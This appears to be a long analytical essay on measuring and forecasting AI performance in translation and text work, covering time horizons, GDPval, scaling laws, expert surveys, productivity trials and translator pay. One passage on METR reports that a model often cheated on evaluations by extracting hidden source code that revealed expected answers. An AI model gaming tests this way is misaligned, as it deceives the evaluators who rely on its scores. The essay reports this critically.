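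Even so, a model can fail tasks shorter than its time horizon and complete longer ones, because length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Growth in time horizons is a poor way to compare text work with software. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum analysis of METR's data, puts growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. In the MIT data, the task length that models can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, or grows about 22-fold a year. This faster growth mostly reflects the flat curve of the MIT data. With a slope of −0.27, raising the success rate from 50% to 57% multiplies the horizon by ten,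 whereas a slope of −1.08 requires a rise to 75%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year.

METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough for its test, and it considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the result can depend on scoring. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR regards none of these figures as robust.

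### Why the two curves differ

Mertens and colleagues favour the explanation that the tasks themselves differ. Many software tasks are chains of steps in which one mistake can ruin the result, and longer tasks have more steps. In a staff training plan, by contrast, one weak paragraph doesn't make the rest useless.

The subject matter alone probably can't explain a fourfold difference, though, because computer and mathematical work in the MIT study has a slope of only −0.29. That family includes writing documentation and training users as well as programming, but the result still suggests the format of the test matters too.

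Much of that format comes from the short answers. One task, which a rater judged to be a week's work, is to design a nine-month leadership programme at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. A person would probably spend much of that week talking to managers and working out details, while the model writes a few hundred words. An outline that short has little room for the mistakes a full programme would contain, so long tasks may look easier than they are. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit would, if anything, hurt performance on long tasks and make the curve steeper. They also note that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely mattered. But the short answers also mean that models seldom attempted anything like a week's work.

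METR also scores work with automatic checks that apply the same criteria every time, whereas a single rater judged nearly every answer in the MIT study. If raters sometimes accept bad answers and reject good ones at random, success rates move towards 50% and the curve flattens. Rating errors alone would turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27 only if raters misjudged about 37% of answers. Errors in the estimated task times also flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Neither kind of error is plausibly large enough to explain the gap alone, though smaller errors of both kinds could explain part of it.

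Human judgement is sometimes the stricter method. METR found that its agents did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of by automatic checks. Scores depend on how many flaws the grading allows. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion experts wrote for it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in September that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of the tasks. With about 13 criteria per document, a model could meet 92% of them and still pass only about a third of the tasks. A rater who asks "could I use this?" might overlook one missing detail and so accept many more answers.

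### Checking the projection for 2030

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the strongest models will produce minimally sufficient answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time, depending on task length. Two of their published figures are enough for a rough check. On tasks of about 1.5 hours, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025:

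| | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Summer 2025 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Start of 2030, same yearly gain | 92% | 2.40 |

The log-odds rose by 0.44 in 1.25 years, or 0.35 a year. Another 4.4 years at that rate gives 92%, which is inside the projected range. This calculation is only an illustration. The researchers' statistical model uses all the ratings of the strongest models, and its published coefficients give about 94% for the same tasks.

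The agreement shows that the arithmetic is sound, but the forecast could still be wrong because both calculations take a trend from little more than a year of model releases and extend it by more than four years. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. Their coefficients imply that the strongest models of late 2026 will have a success rate of about 81% on 1.5-hour tasks, so repeating the survey with those models would provide an early test of the projection.

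"Minimally sufficient" is also a modest standard, since it includes work worse than an average employee's. The projected rate is 85% to 96% for work at least as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for better work. Someone still has to find the failures, and the rate doesn't distinguish minor ones from serious ones. A letter with a clumsy opening and one that promises the wrong refund can each count as one failure.

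The scenarios also supply facts that a real worker would have to look up in files or get from a client, and they exclude tasks that depend on a long exchange with other people. For example, the test would not include a translator asking a client about an ambiguous clause.

### Comparing models with professionals on GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval test compares models' answers with real human work, whereas the MIT raters compared them with their own idea of an average worker. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the test's 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including editors, journalists, lawyers and customer service representatives. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, often with files attached, and produced their own versions of the finished work. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare a model's version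 with the human one, without knowing which is which, and judge which is better or whether they are equally good.

The tasks are longer than most of those in the MIT study. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, they take a professional about a day, although they too are self-contained, which makes them less realistic. The first result below comes from Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) and the others from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*:

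| Model | Reported | As good as or better than the professional |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The best score on GDPval rose by 37 points in seven months, while the MIT success rates rose by 8 to 10 points a year. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes progress on the test as roughly linear, but linear progress can still be fast. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because a small improvement can reverse many close comparisons. Developers can also target the test, and OpenAI reports that further training raised an experimental GPT-5's score. But models may also have improved faster since August 2025, when the newest model in the MIT study appeared. If so, the MIT projection could be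 too low, even though it is described as an upper bound.

The average over all GDPval tasks may be misleading for writers and translators. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge work* (2025) broke down the first results by file format. Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides but only 14% on plain text, compared with 22% for GPT-5. OpenAI noted that Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, which can't help much in plain text. If the breakdown leaves out ties, that may also partly explain the low figures. A similar breakdown for the 2026 models would show whether their gains extend to plain text.

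The most recent scores no longer include a comparison with professionals. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported results from GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis in which models can browse the web and run software. GDPval-AA compares models' work in pairs and converts the results into Elo ratings. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The three are effectively tied, since the margins of error are about 26 points.

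These ratings can't be converted into scores against professionals. In the July results, GPT-5.5 was 531 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies that it would win about 96% of their direct comparisons. Their earlier scores against professionals, 84.9% and 67.3%, imply that it would win only about 73%. The tasks came from the same collection, but the tools and the method of comparison had changed. An evaluator would have to include professionals' work in the comparisons again to find out how the latest models compare with professionals.

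## Forecasting future quality from past scores

Like the MIT projection for 2030, forecasts of translation quality depend heavily on which curve the forecaster fits to past results. An evaluator can make this weakness visible by working in five steps:

1. Choose an outcome that still has room to improve, not a saturated test.
2. Choose an input. The date is simplest, but using it assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. Model size, training data and computing power are closer to the causes, but someone then has to forecast those too, and developers often don't publish them.
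3. Fit several curves to the past scores.
4. Hide the latest scores, refit the curves to the rest and check how well each one predicts the hidden scores. This is called back-testing.
5. Report a range that covers both the random error in the scores and the disagreement between the curves.

### Three curves that agree about the past

Suppose a test has 400 hard texts with verification rules, and the best system's pass rate rises from 30% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. The simplest curve is a straight line that adds 5 points a year. A logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, C:

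pass rate = C / (1 + e^−(a + b × years since 2021))

With C fixed at 100%, *a* is −0.85 and *b* is 0.21. If the analyst leaves the ceiling free, other values fit too, such as a C of 75% with an *a* of −0.41 and a *b* of 0.28. For simplicity, all three curves here go through the first and last scores:

| Year | Score | Straight line | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
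| 2022 | 36% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 2023 | 39% | 40% | 39% | 41% |
| 2024 | 46% | 45% | 45% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2030 | | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| 2035 | | 100% | 89% | 73% |

Every curve comes within 2 points of each past score. With 400 texts, the margin of error on each score is about 5 points, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right. Yet the curves' forecasts for 2035 are up to 27 points apart, and the straight line reaches 105% in 2036, which is impossible.

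Back-testing doesn't help much here. If the evaluator hides the last two scores and draws the curves through those from 2021 and 2024, the curves predict 57%, 57% and 55% for 2026, all close to the actual 55%. But accuracy two years ahead is weak evidence of accuracy nine years ahead, and few translation series are long enough for a nine-year back-test.

Evidence from outside the series can help more. For example, the evaluator could check how many texts have a faulty rule or leave out information that a translator needs. A ceiling of 75% is plausible if a quarter of them do, but probably not if hardly any do.

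### Translated's straight line

Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* extends a straight line in this way. The company sells translation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that machines are improving. It measures "Time to Edit", the average number of seconds per word that a professional spends checking and correcting a machine's suggestion. Its records cover more than 2 billion suggestions edited by 136,000 freelancers.

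According to The Next Web (2023), the time fell from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023, and would reach 1 second in around five years. Translated says that at 1 second, checking a machine's translation takes no longer than checking a colleague's translation that needs no changes, and it calls this point the "singularity". In a press release carried by Silicon UK, the company estimated that this point was about six years away. Both estimates give a date of roughly 2028.

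Other curves through the same two figures give very different dates:

| Curve | Halfway through the period | Reaches 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.75 seconds | 2028 |
| Same percentage fall every year | 2.65 seconds | 2032 |
| Fall that levels off at 1.2 seconds | 2.56 seconds | never |

Translated has far more data than these two points and describes the trend as surprisingly linear, which supports using a straight line for the past. But that line reaches zero in 2033, which is impossible because translators need time to read the text they check. The trend must therefore flatten before it reaches zero, but we can't tell from the past data whether it will flatten before it reaches 1 second.

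A more serious problem is that Translated left out every sentence that the translator didn't change. Suppose checking a sentence that needs no change takes 1 second a word, and correcting a faulty one takes 3. If the share of sentences that need no change rises from 20% to 60%, the average over all sentences falls from 2.6 seconds a word to 1.8, but Translated's measure stays at 3. The company also compares machine sentences that needed editing with colleagues' sentences that didn't, so its measure could stay above 1 second even if machines translated as well as colleagues.

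Translated also dropped sentences that took more than 10 seconds a word, which probably removed some of the worst translations. It excluded jobs for large customers, whose customised systems do better than average. It kept only six target languages, all with plenty of training data (English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), so the forecast doesn't apply to Thai or Welsh.

An editing time of 1 second per word wouldn't make the output "a perfect translation", although Translated uses that phrase. The company counted about 50 errors per 1,000 words in machine output, and about 10 after a top translator's review. Editing can also get faster because translators check less carefully, though Translated reports that the error rate in finished work hardly changed.

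The predicted date hasn't arrived. Marco Trombetti, Translated's chief executive, told MultiLingual that it was hard to say when the point would come. *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (OKDiario, March 2026) implied a date of about 2030. That could mean progress has slowed, or it could be a loose retelling of the original claim. A fair test would give translators a mixture of machine and human translations without telling them which is which, and time every sentence whether or not they change it.

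### Scaling laws for translation

A scaling law forecasts a model's performance from inputs such as its size, rather than from the date. Researchers train several small models, fit a formula to their results and use it to predict how a larger one will do. They usually predict loss, which here measures how badly a model predicts each next word of a reference translation.

Ghorbani and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) studied models with two parts, an encoder that processes the source text and a decoder that writes the translation. They found that loss follows a power law in the sizes of both:

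loss = L∞ + c / (Nₑ^p × N_d^q)

Nₑ and N_d are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and decoder, and *c*, *p* and *q* are constants the researchers estimate from the results. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model became, because a text has several good translations and no model can predict with certainty which one the reference contains.

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss by less than the one before. Suppose the irreducible loss is 0.8 and every tenfold increase halves the rest. A model with a loss of 1.6 would then improve to 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 as it grew 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger.

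When Ghorbani and colleagues fitted the formula to models with only the encoder or only the decoder enlarged, it also almost perfectly predicted the loss of models with both enlarged. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) used the same approach for multilingual models, enlarging the encoder and decoder in proportion because that gives the best results.

Nobody pays for low loss, so a forecaster has to convert it into translation quality. In the experiments in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), this was easy because BLEU rose almost in a straight line as loss fell. Isik and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) showed that the conversion can fail. They studied models that first learn from general text and then from translations, and proposed a law that predicts BLEU directly:

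BLEU = (log(A × D^α))^β

D is the amount of general text, and A, α and β are fitted constants. If β is 1, each doubling of the text adds the same number of BLEU points.

This law worked only when the general text suited the translation task. For English–French, when the general text contained no French, BLEU went up and down as the amount of text grew, even though loss kept improving as predicted. A forecaster who looked only at loss would have wrongly expected translations to improve steadily. This problem did not occur when the general text was entirely French.

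One likely reason is that loss measures how well the model predicts each word separately, given the correct earlier words. BLEU is computed on a translation the model writes by itself, where one bad choice can spoil the words that follow.

### Larger models and other languages

LLMs have no separate encoder. In *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2024) trained six models of this type, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 471 million sentence pairs in eight languages.

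A power law in model size, fitted to the five smaller models, predicted the largest model's result poorly. A formula that also included the amount of training data came close, but it was inaccurate when fitted to fewer models. The jump from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters is modest, and extrapolating much further could be even less reliable. The researchers suggest that a law fitted to models of around 10 billion parameters might work at 70 billion and fail completely at 500 billion.

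The laws didn't transfer between languages or subjects either. Loss was lower for English–German than for English–French, although the training data had nearly twice as many English–French pairs. Among subjects, loss was lowest for a type of investor document whose structure is set by law and highest for general text, which made up most of the training data. Caillaut and colleagues advised against using a law fitted to one language direction to predict another.

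The choice of metric also changed the forecast:

| Parameters | General text, BLEU | General text, COMET | Financial text, BLEU | Financial text, CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 29.6 | 81.3 | 44.6 | 80.9 |
| 160 million | 32.4 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 81.8 |
| 410 million | 33.6 | 84.8 | 50.9 | 81.7 |
| 1 billion | 34.4 | 85.1 | 53.3 | 81.6 |
| 6.9 billion | 36.1 | 85.9 | 58.3 | 81.4 |

On financial text, BLEU rises by 9 points as models grow from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, while CometKiwi falls slightly. Caillaut and colleagues suspect that CometKiwi, which uses no reference translation, is unsuited to specialised text. That is plausible, but BLEU may exaggerate the gain, since larger models may just be better at reproducing the stock phrases of financial documents.

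Model size can also be a misleading guide to quality if the training data is ignored. According to the fitted law, the 610-million-parameter model would match the 6.9-billion one if it had twice as much data. On general text, the 410-million model already equalled the COMET score of Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters.

These laws are therefore most useful to a developer planning a somewhat larger version of its own model, and much less useful for forecasting the best system in 2030. They are based on model size and training data, so they can't predict gains from other changes. In Tencent's tests, for example, the same models translated better when they wrote out some reasoning first.

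### What experts expected

Another approach is to ask experts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. According to its summary of results, the researchers predicted that AI would outperform humans at translating languages by 2024.

The question was when AI could roughly match the translations of a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation" for most types of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic. This only had to be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. A chart caption in the same paper describes the milestones as expert or professional performance, which is a much higher standard.

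Only 42 of the respondents answered this question. Some gave a date and others gave probabilities, and Grace and colleagues combined the answers to get a median of eight years. Later surveys asked about the same milestone:

| Survey | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | When is there a 50% chance? | 2023 |
| 2016 | How likely is it within ten years? | 50% by 2026 |
| 2019, new respondents | How likely is it within five and ten years? | 30% by 2024, 80% by 2029 |
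| 2019, people from the 2016 survey | When is there a 50% chance? | 2029 |
| 2022 | When is there a 50% chance? | 2027 |

In the first two rows, the form of the question alone changed the answer by three years. The 2019 figures come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), whose survey asked when the milestone would be "achieved and made public". That is a stricter condition than feasibility, so later dates don't necessarily mean that opinions had changed. The samples were also small. Thirteen new respondents gave probabilities, and nine people from the earlier survey gave dates from 1 to 200 years away.

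AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused nearly all the 2016 questions, so its answer is easier to compare with the 2016 one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the translation question in 2023, with about 250 estimates for each task. Across 32 repeated tasks, the expected dates moved one year earlier on average.

### How the forecasts have done

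Levermore (2023) graded the 2016 survey's 32 milestones in February 2023 using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Moving all their dates substantially earlier or later made the score worse.

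Levermore judged that machines hadn't yet reached the translation milestone, which is debatable. The grading listed the experts' forecast as 10%, so the milestone added only 0.01 to the total before averaging. The opposite judgement would have added 0.81 and raised the overall score from 0.21 to 0.24, removing most of the experts' apparent advantage over always answering 50%.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, also judged the translation milestone unmet in 2023. Overall, the 2016 experts predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 experts did far worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected, some before the survey took place, and none came later.

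Alexander suggests that people tend to pick a date a comfortable distance away, whatever year they are asked. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast moved three years later. The translation forecast moved four years later, from 2023 to 2027, while translation systems were improving. The 2016 experts may therefore have been partly lucky that a comfortable distance was about right.

Machines probably reached the translation milestone by about 2024. In that year's WMT tests, raters judged English–German machine translations to be level with professional ones. In 2025, at least one machine system beat the professional reference in nine of 15 language pairs. WMT doesn't test untrained bilinguals, but they would presumably do worse than professionals on most texts. If so, the 2016 forecast of 2023 or 2024 was about right, and the 2022 forecast of 2027 was about three years too late. The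 30% chance that the 2019 respondents gave for 2024 was too low, even though they were answering a stricter question.

The 2016 survey's summary said that AI would outperform humans by 2024, but human translation from scratch still ranked first overall in the 2026 ratings, largely because of speech. A reader who relies on the summary could therefore call the forecast wrong, even though it was probably right as the survey question was worded. Forecasters can avoid such disputes by naming the test texts, the people the machine must match and the grading date before anyone makes a prediction.

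## Estimating how much working time better models save

An agency can't work out from a forecast of translation quality, even a correct one, how many hours of work it will have to pay for. A better draft needs less correction, but the translator still has to check all of it. Economic forecasts use hours and wages, so someone has to measure how many minutes an improvement saves.

Comparing translators who use AI with those who don't is unreliable, because the two groups may have worked at different speeds even without AI. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning models to translators by chance. With enough translators, the groups are alike on average in everything except the model, so any large difference in time probably comes from the model. The researcher also has to grade the finished work, since translators can save time by checking less.

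### Merali's experiment with translators

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used such a trial to relate translators' speed to training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. It worked like this:

1. Merali recruited 300 professional translators through freelance websites, a third each for Spanish, Hindi and Arabic.
2. Each translated one English text without help, which gave a measure of skill.
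3. Merali randomly gave each translator one of 13 LLMs, or no AI at all.
4. Each translated five more texts of about 90 words, which brought the total to 1,800 tasks.
5. Three experienced translators graded each result on a seven-point scale.

Participants earned $10 for all six texts, plus $2 for each text with an average grade of at least 6. The bonus was larger than the basic pay of $1.67 per text, so participants who rushed could lose more than half of their possible earnings.

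Translators without AI averaged 601 seconds per text and those with AI averaged 414, or 31% less. This figure is imprecise because the group without AI translated only 108 of the 1,500 texts that followed the first one. The true saving could plausibly be between 14% and 48%.

The main result compares the models with one another. The intervals here come from the standard errors in the paper:

| Outcome | Effect of ten times more compute | 95% interval |
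|---|---|---|
| Time per text | −12.3% | −5% to −20% |
| Grade | +0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations) | 0.19 to 0.31 points |
| Earnings per minute | +16.1% | 4% to 29% |

Earnings rose by more than speed alone would explain because better translations also earned more bonuses.

Less skilled translators saved about four times as much time as more skilled ones. Merali measured skill by speed, splitting the participants by how quickly they had finished the first text. Ten times more compute cut the slower group's time by 21.1% (90 seconds) and the faster group's by 4.9% (21 seconds), and the faster group's gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Both percentages are relative to the overall average time. The slower group presumably took longer than average, so its percentage gain is probably somewhat overstated.

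The largest model in the experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now more than two years old, and the models' training compute varied by a factor of only slightly over 100. The results therefore don't show whether the same relationship holds for the models of late 2026.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

A follow-up with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), used a similar design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and evaluating contracts with suppliers. People finished about 8% faster for each year later that their model was released.

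Merali attributed 56% of this gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms. Ten times more compute cut task time by about 6%. Compute was growing 6.1-fold a year, or 0.79 of a tenfold step, so it accounted for a yearly cut of about 4.8% out of a total of 8.3%. (That is actually 58%, the figure in the paper's closing discussion.)

This split is much less certain than the overall 8%. If compute had no effect, about three experiments in ten would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero. The calculation also doesn't hold release date constant. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the compute figure probably includes some of the benefit of the algorithms. The translation result may have the same problem.

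The gain was 10.7% a year on analysis and writing tasks, which are the closest to translation. On tasks that needed several steps in other software, it was 4.8% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, participants had only a text chat window, and current models that can operate software themselves might do much better on these multi-step tasks.

### Extending the result to later years

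Suppose that training compute keeps growing sixfold a year. A sixfold increase is log₁₀ 6, or 0.78, of a tenfold step. If each tenfold step leaves 87.7% of the working time, then:

time left after one year = 0.877^0.78 = 0.90

time left after five years = 0.877^(5 × 0.78) = 0.60

Translators would need about 10% less time each year and 40% less after five years.

The result depends on how the analyst expresses the saving. Merali's 12.3% is a saving of 51 seconds divided by the average of 414. When Merali analysed the logarithm of time, which measures percentage changes directly, ten times more compute saved only about 9%. These are the forecasts for a text that now takes 414 seconds:

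| Saving per tenfold step | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3% | 248 seconds | 149 seconds |
| 9% | 287 seconds | 199 seconds |
| 51 seconds | 216 seconds | 17 seconds |

The last figure is impossible if the translator still checks the work. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) cites average reading speeds of 200 to 330 words a minute. Even at the top speed, reading a 90-word text and its translation once takes about 33 seconds. The other two forecasts are possible but very uncertain, because compute growing sixfold a year would increase nearly 8,000-fold in five years, far beyond the range tested in the experiment.

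These curves can't show when the translator is no longer needed. A person worked on every translation that Merali timed, so the results measure only how long people take with a model's help. A client who publishes machine output unread cuts the translator's time to zero at once. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the output is wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

The follow-up shows that the time curve can be misleading. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7 and people with AI averaged 4.3, but the strongest models' unedited answers scored above 6. People apparently made these answers worse, yet the curve still counts the time they spent doing so as necessary work.

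People with stronger models also got no better grades than people with weaker ones. I wouldn't assume this applies to translators, whose grades did rise with compute. To find out whether a translator still adds anything, an evaluator has to grade the unedited machine output alongside the edited versions, which Merali didn't report doing for translation.

### Post-editing on real jobs

Ninety-word texts leave out much of a translator's normal work, such as keeping terms consistent across a long document. Terribile studied records from the translation agency TranslateMedia from January 2019 to June 2021, covering 90 million words in 11 language pairs. Unlike Translated's editing-time series, these records include sentences that the translator left unchanged.

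Post-editors worked through 66% more words per hour than people translating from scratch. This saved them about 40% of their time, because each word took 1/1.66, or about 60%, as long. Terribile mistakenly gives the time saving as 66%. Merali's 31% time saving is equivalent to a 45% gain in speed.

Confusing speed gains with time savings can badly distort an economic forecast. In the follow-up, Merali estimated that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in ten years. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%) and an average speed gain of 175%. But the formula requires the share of costs saved, which can't exceed 100%. Work done 2.75 times as fast takes 64% less time, and using that figure lowers the estimate to about 7%.

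The agency's average also combines very different results for different languages. Post-editing was 130% faster than translation from scratch for English into French but 7% slower for English into Swedish. For English into Polish, it was 18% faster on average, but 4% slower once Terribile removed the extreme values. One of these was a job done at 9,721 words an hour, which is hardly possible for someone who reads both texts and makes corrections.

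The agency and its clients chose which jobs to post-edit, rather than assigning them at random. Those texts tended to be well structured and repetitive, so some would have been quick to translate anyway. The software also stopped timing after two minutes without activity, so the records leave out time spent on longer research.

The agency used neural systems that predate LLMs. More recently, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025), in *Extending CREAMT*, had four literary translators work on parts of a Margaret Atwood novel, from English into Italian:

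| Starting point | Total time | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 draft | 64 minutes | 54 |
| Draft from a small model trained on literature | 87 minutes | 71 |
| From scratch | 116 minutes | |
| GPT-3.5 draft | 120 minutes | 52 |

The GPT-4 draft cut translation time by 44%, while the GPT-3.5 draft saved no time. The exact figures mean little because there were only four translators, who each worked on different passages with each model. The translators changed slightly less of the GPT-3.5 draft than of the GPT-4 draft but took almost twice as long, perhaps because the changes were harder to work out.

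Counting edits is therefore a poor substitute for timing people, although some agencies use edit counts to set pay. Terribile also found no strong correlation between the number of edits and the time taken in the agency's records. Better drafts don't always save time either. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes a 2021 experiment with 30 professionals and 13 translation systems, which found that the link between draft quality and editing speed was far from simple.

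This makes some recent results hard to interpret. In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) tested an LLM that corrects machine translations before a person sees them, using 71,262 segments from real jobs. The LLM reduced the edit rate for Google Translate's output from 0.21 to 0.12, a drop of 43%, but they didn't measure time. If correction time also fell by 43%, the translator who spends 40 minutes checking a contract and 20 correcting it would save about 9 minutes of the hour, or 14%.

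Software that points out likely errors might also shorten the checking, but so far there is little evidence that it does. Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (*Smarter edits?*, 2026) timed eight professionals editing English–Dutch translations with and without such help. Neither highlighted errors nor suggested corrections made them faster on average, although six of the eight believed the suggestions had.

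The highlights did seem to improve accuracy. The researchers had planted serious errors, such as a missing negation, in every text. Translators fixed 62.5% of these errors without highlights and about 91% with highlights. The 91% figure overstates how well the software would do alone, because the researchers highlighted by hand the planted errors that it had missed. The 62.5% figure is a concern for any estimate of time saved, since post-editing may be fast partly because people overlook errors.

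### Who keeps the time saved

In Merali's translation experiment, faster translators earned more per minute because the pay for each text was fixed. CLEAR Global, an organisation that works on language technology for neglected languages, objects that clients often pay much less for post-editing than for translation. The 16.1% rise in earnings may therefore not carry over to the market, though the objection doesn't affect the time measurements.

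Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, surveyed freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland about their rates. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 per word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, or 40% less. At the lower rate, a translator has to work 67% faster to earn the same per hour. If the same cut applied to the speeds measured in the other studies, hourly earnings would change like this:

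| Case | Speed gain | Change in hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Agency, English–Swedish | −7% | −44% |
| Merali's translators, average | 45% | −13% |
| Agency, all languages | 66% | about 0 |
| Novel, GPT-4 draft | 80% | +8% |
| Agency, English–French | 130% | +38% |

The table combines rates and speeds from different countries and years, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a cut of this size could cancel out the benefit of a typical speed gain. Some cuts are much deeper. One subtitle translator quoted in FT中文网's *How AI has de-skilled translation* said that an agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. That translator would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same per hour.

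Charging by the hour avoids the cut in hourly pay, and most freelancers in both countries prefer it for post-editing. Some in Switzerland have managed to get hourly rates from direct clients, averaging 94 francs (about €99). But the client then gets the savings when the work takes less time. If a job takes six hours instead of ten, the translator earns 40% less for it and has to find other work for the remaining four.

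Merali's papers don't answer the objection, and the follow-up acknowledges that it doesn't capture changes in wages. The best reply is probably that rate cuts are not universal. Girletti and Lefer cite a 2024 survey in which about 70% of some 600 respondents, most of them freelancers, said their rates had stayed the same or risen. But another European survey of 919 freelancers that year found an overall fall in prices for the first time.

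A translator's income can fall even when rates stay the same. If an agency keeps paying €0.10 per word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing but moves her from translation to post-editing, she earns 40% less per word.

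## Forecasting automation and employment in language work

A client can also stop paying for a translator's time altogether. There are three options for any document: publish the machine's raw output, pay a translator to post-edit it, or pay for a translation from scratch. A client who cares only about money picks the one with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = labour + (chance of a serious error × loss if one occurs)

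Take one document, with invented figures:

| | Labour | Chance of a serious error | Expected cost if an error loses $500 | Expected cost if an error loses $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | $0 | 2% | $10 | $1,000 |
| Post-editing | $40 | 0.2% | $41 | $140 |
| From scratch | $100 | 0.2% | $101 | $200 |

A product listing might belong in the $500 column and a contract in the $50,000 column. If a better model cuts the raw error rate to 0.25%, the expected cost of the raw contract falls to $125, which is $15 less than post-editing. The translator then loses the job, even though serious errors are still slightly more common in raw output than in post-edited text. Many clients face similar prices and losses, so a small gain in quality can quickly move a whole type of document to raw output.

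Post-editing is worth paying for only if the possible loss is above a break-even point, which is the cost of editing divided by the reduction in the error rate. The table shows this point under two assumptions about the editor:

| Serious errors in raw output | Edited text always has 0.2% | Editor removes 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2,222 | $2,222 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $4,444 |
| 0.5% | $13,333 | $8,889 |
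| 0.25% | $80,000 | $17,778 |

Raw output becomes the best choice for the contract only under the first assumption. If editors still remove nine errors in ten from the better draft, post-editing it is expected to cost $52.50 and remains the best choice. Which assumption is more accurate depends on whether people stay alert when errors become rare, and there is little evidence on that.

Clients also rarely know the error rate. When edited text has an error rate of 0.2%, raw output is the better choice for the contract only if its rate is below 0.28%. To be 95% confident of that, someone would have to check about 1,070 similar documents and find no serious errors. Most clients will rely on reputation or a few samples, so they may switch too early or too late.

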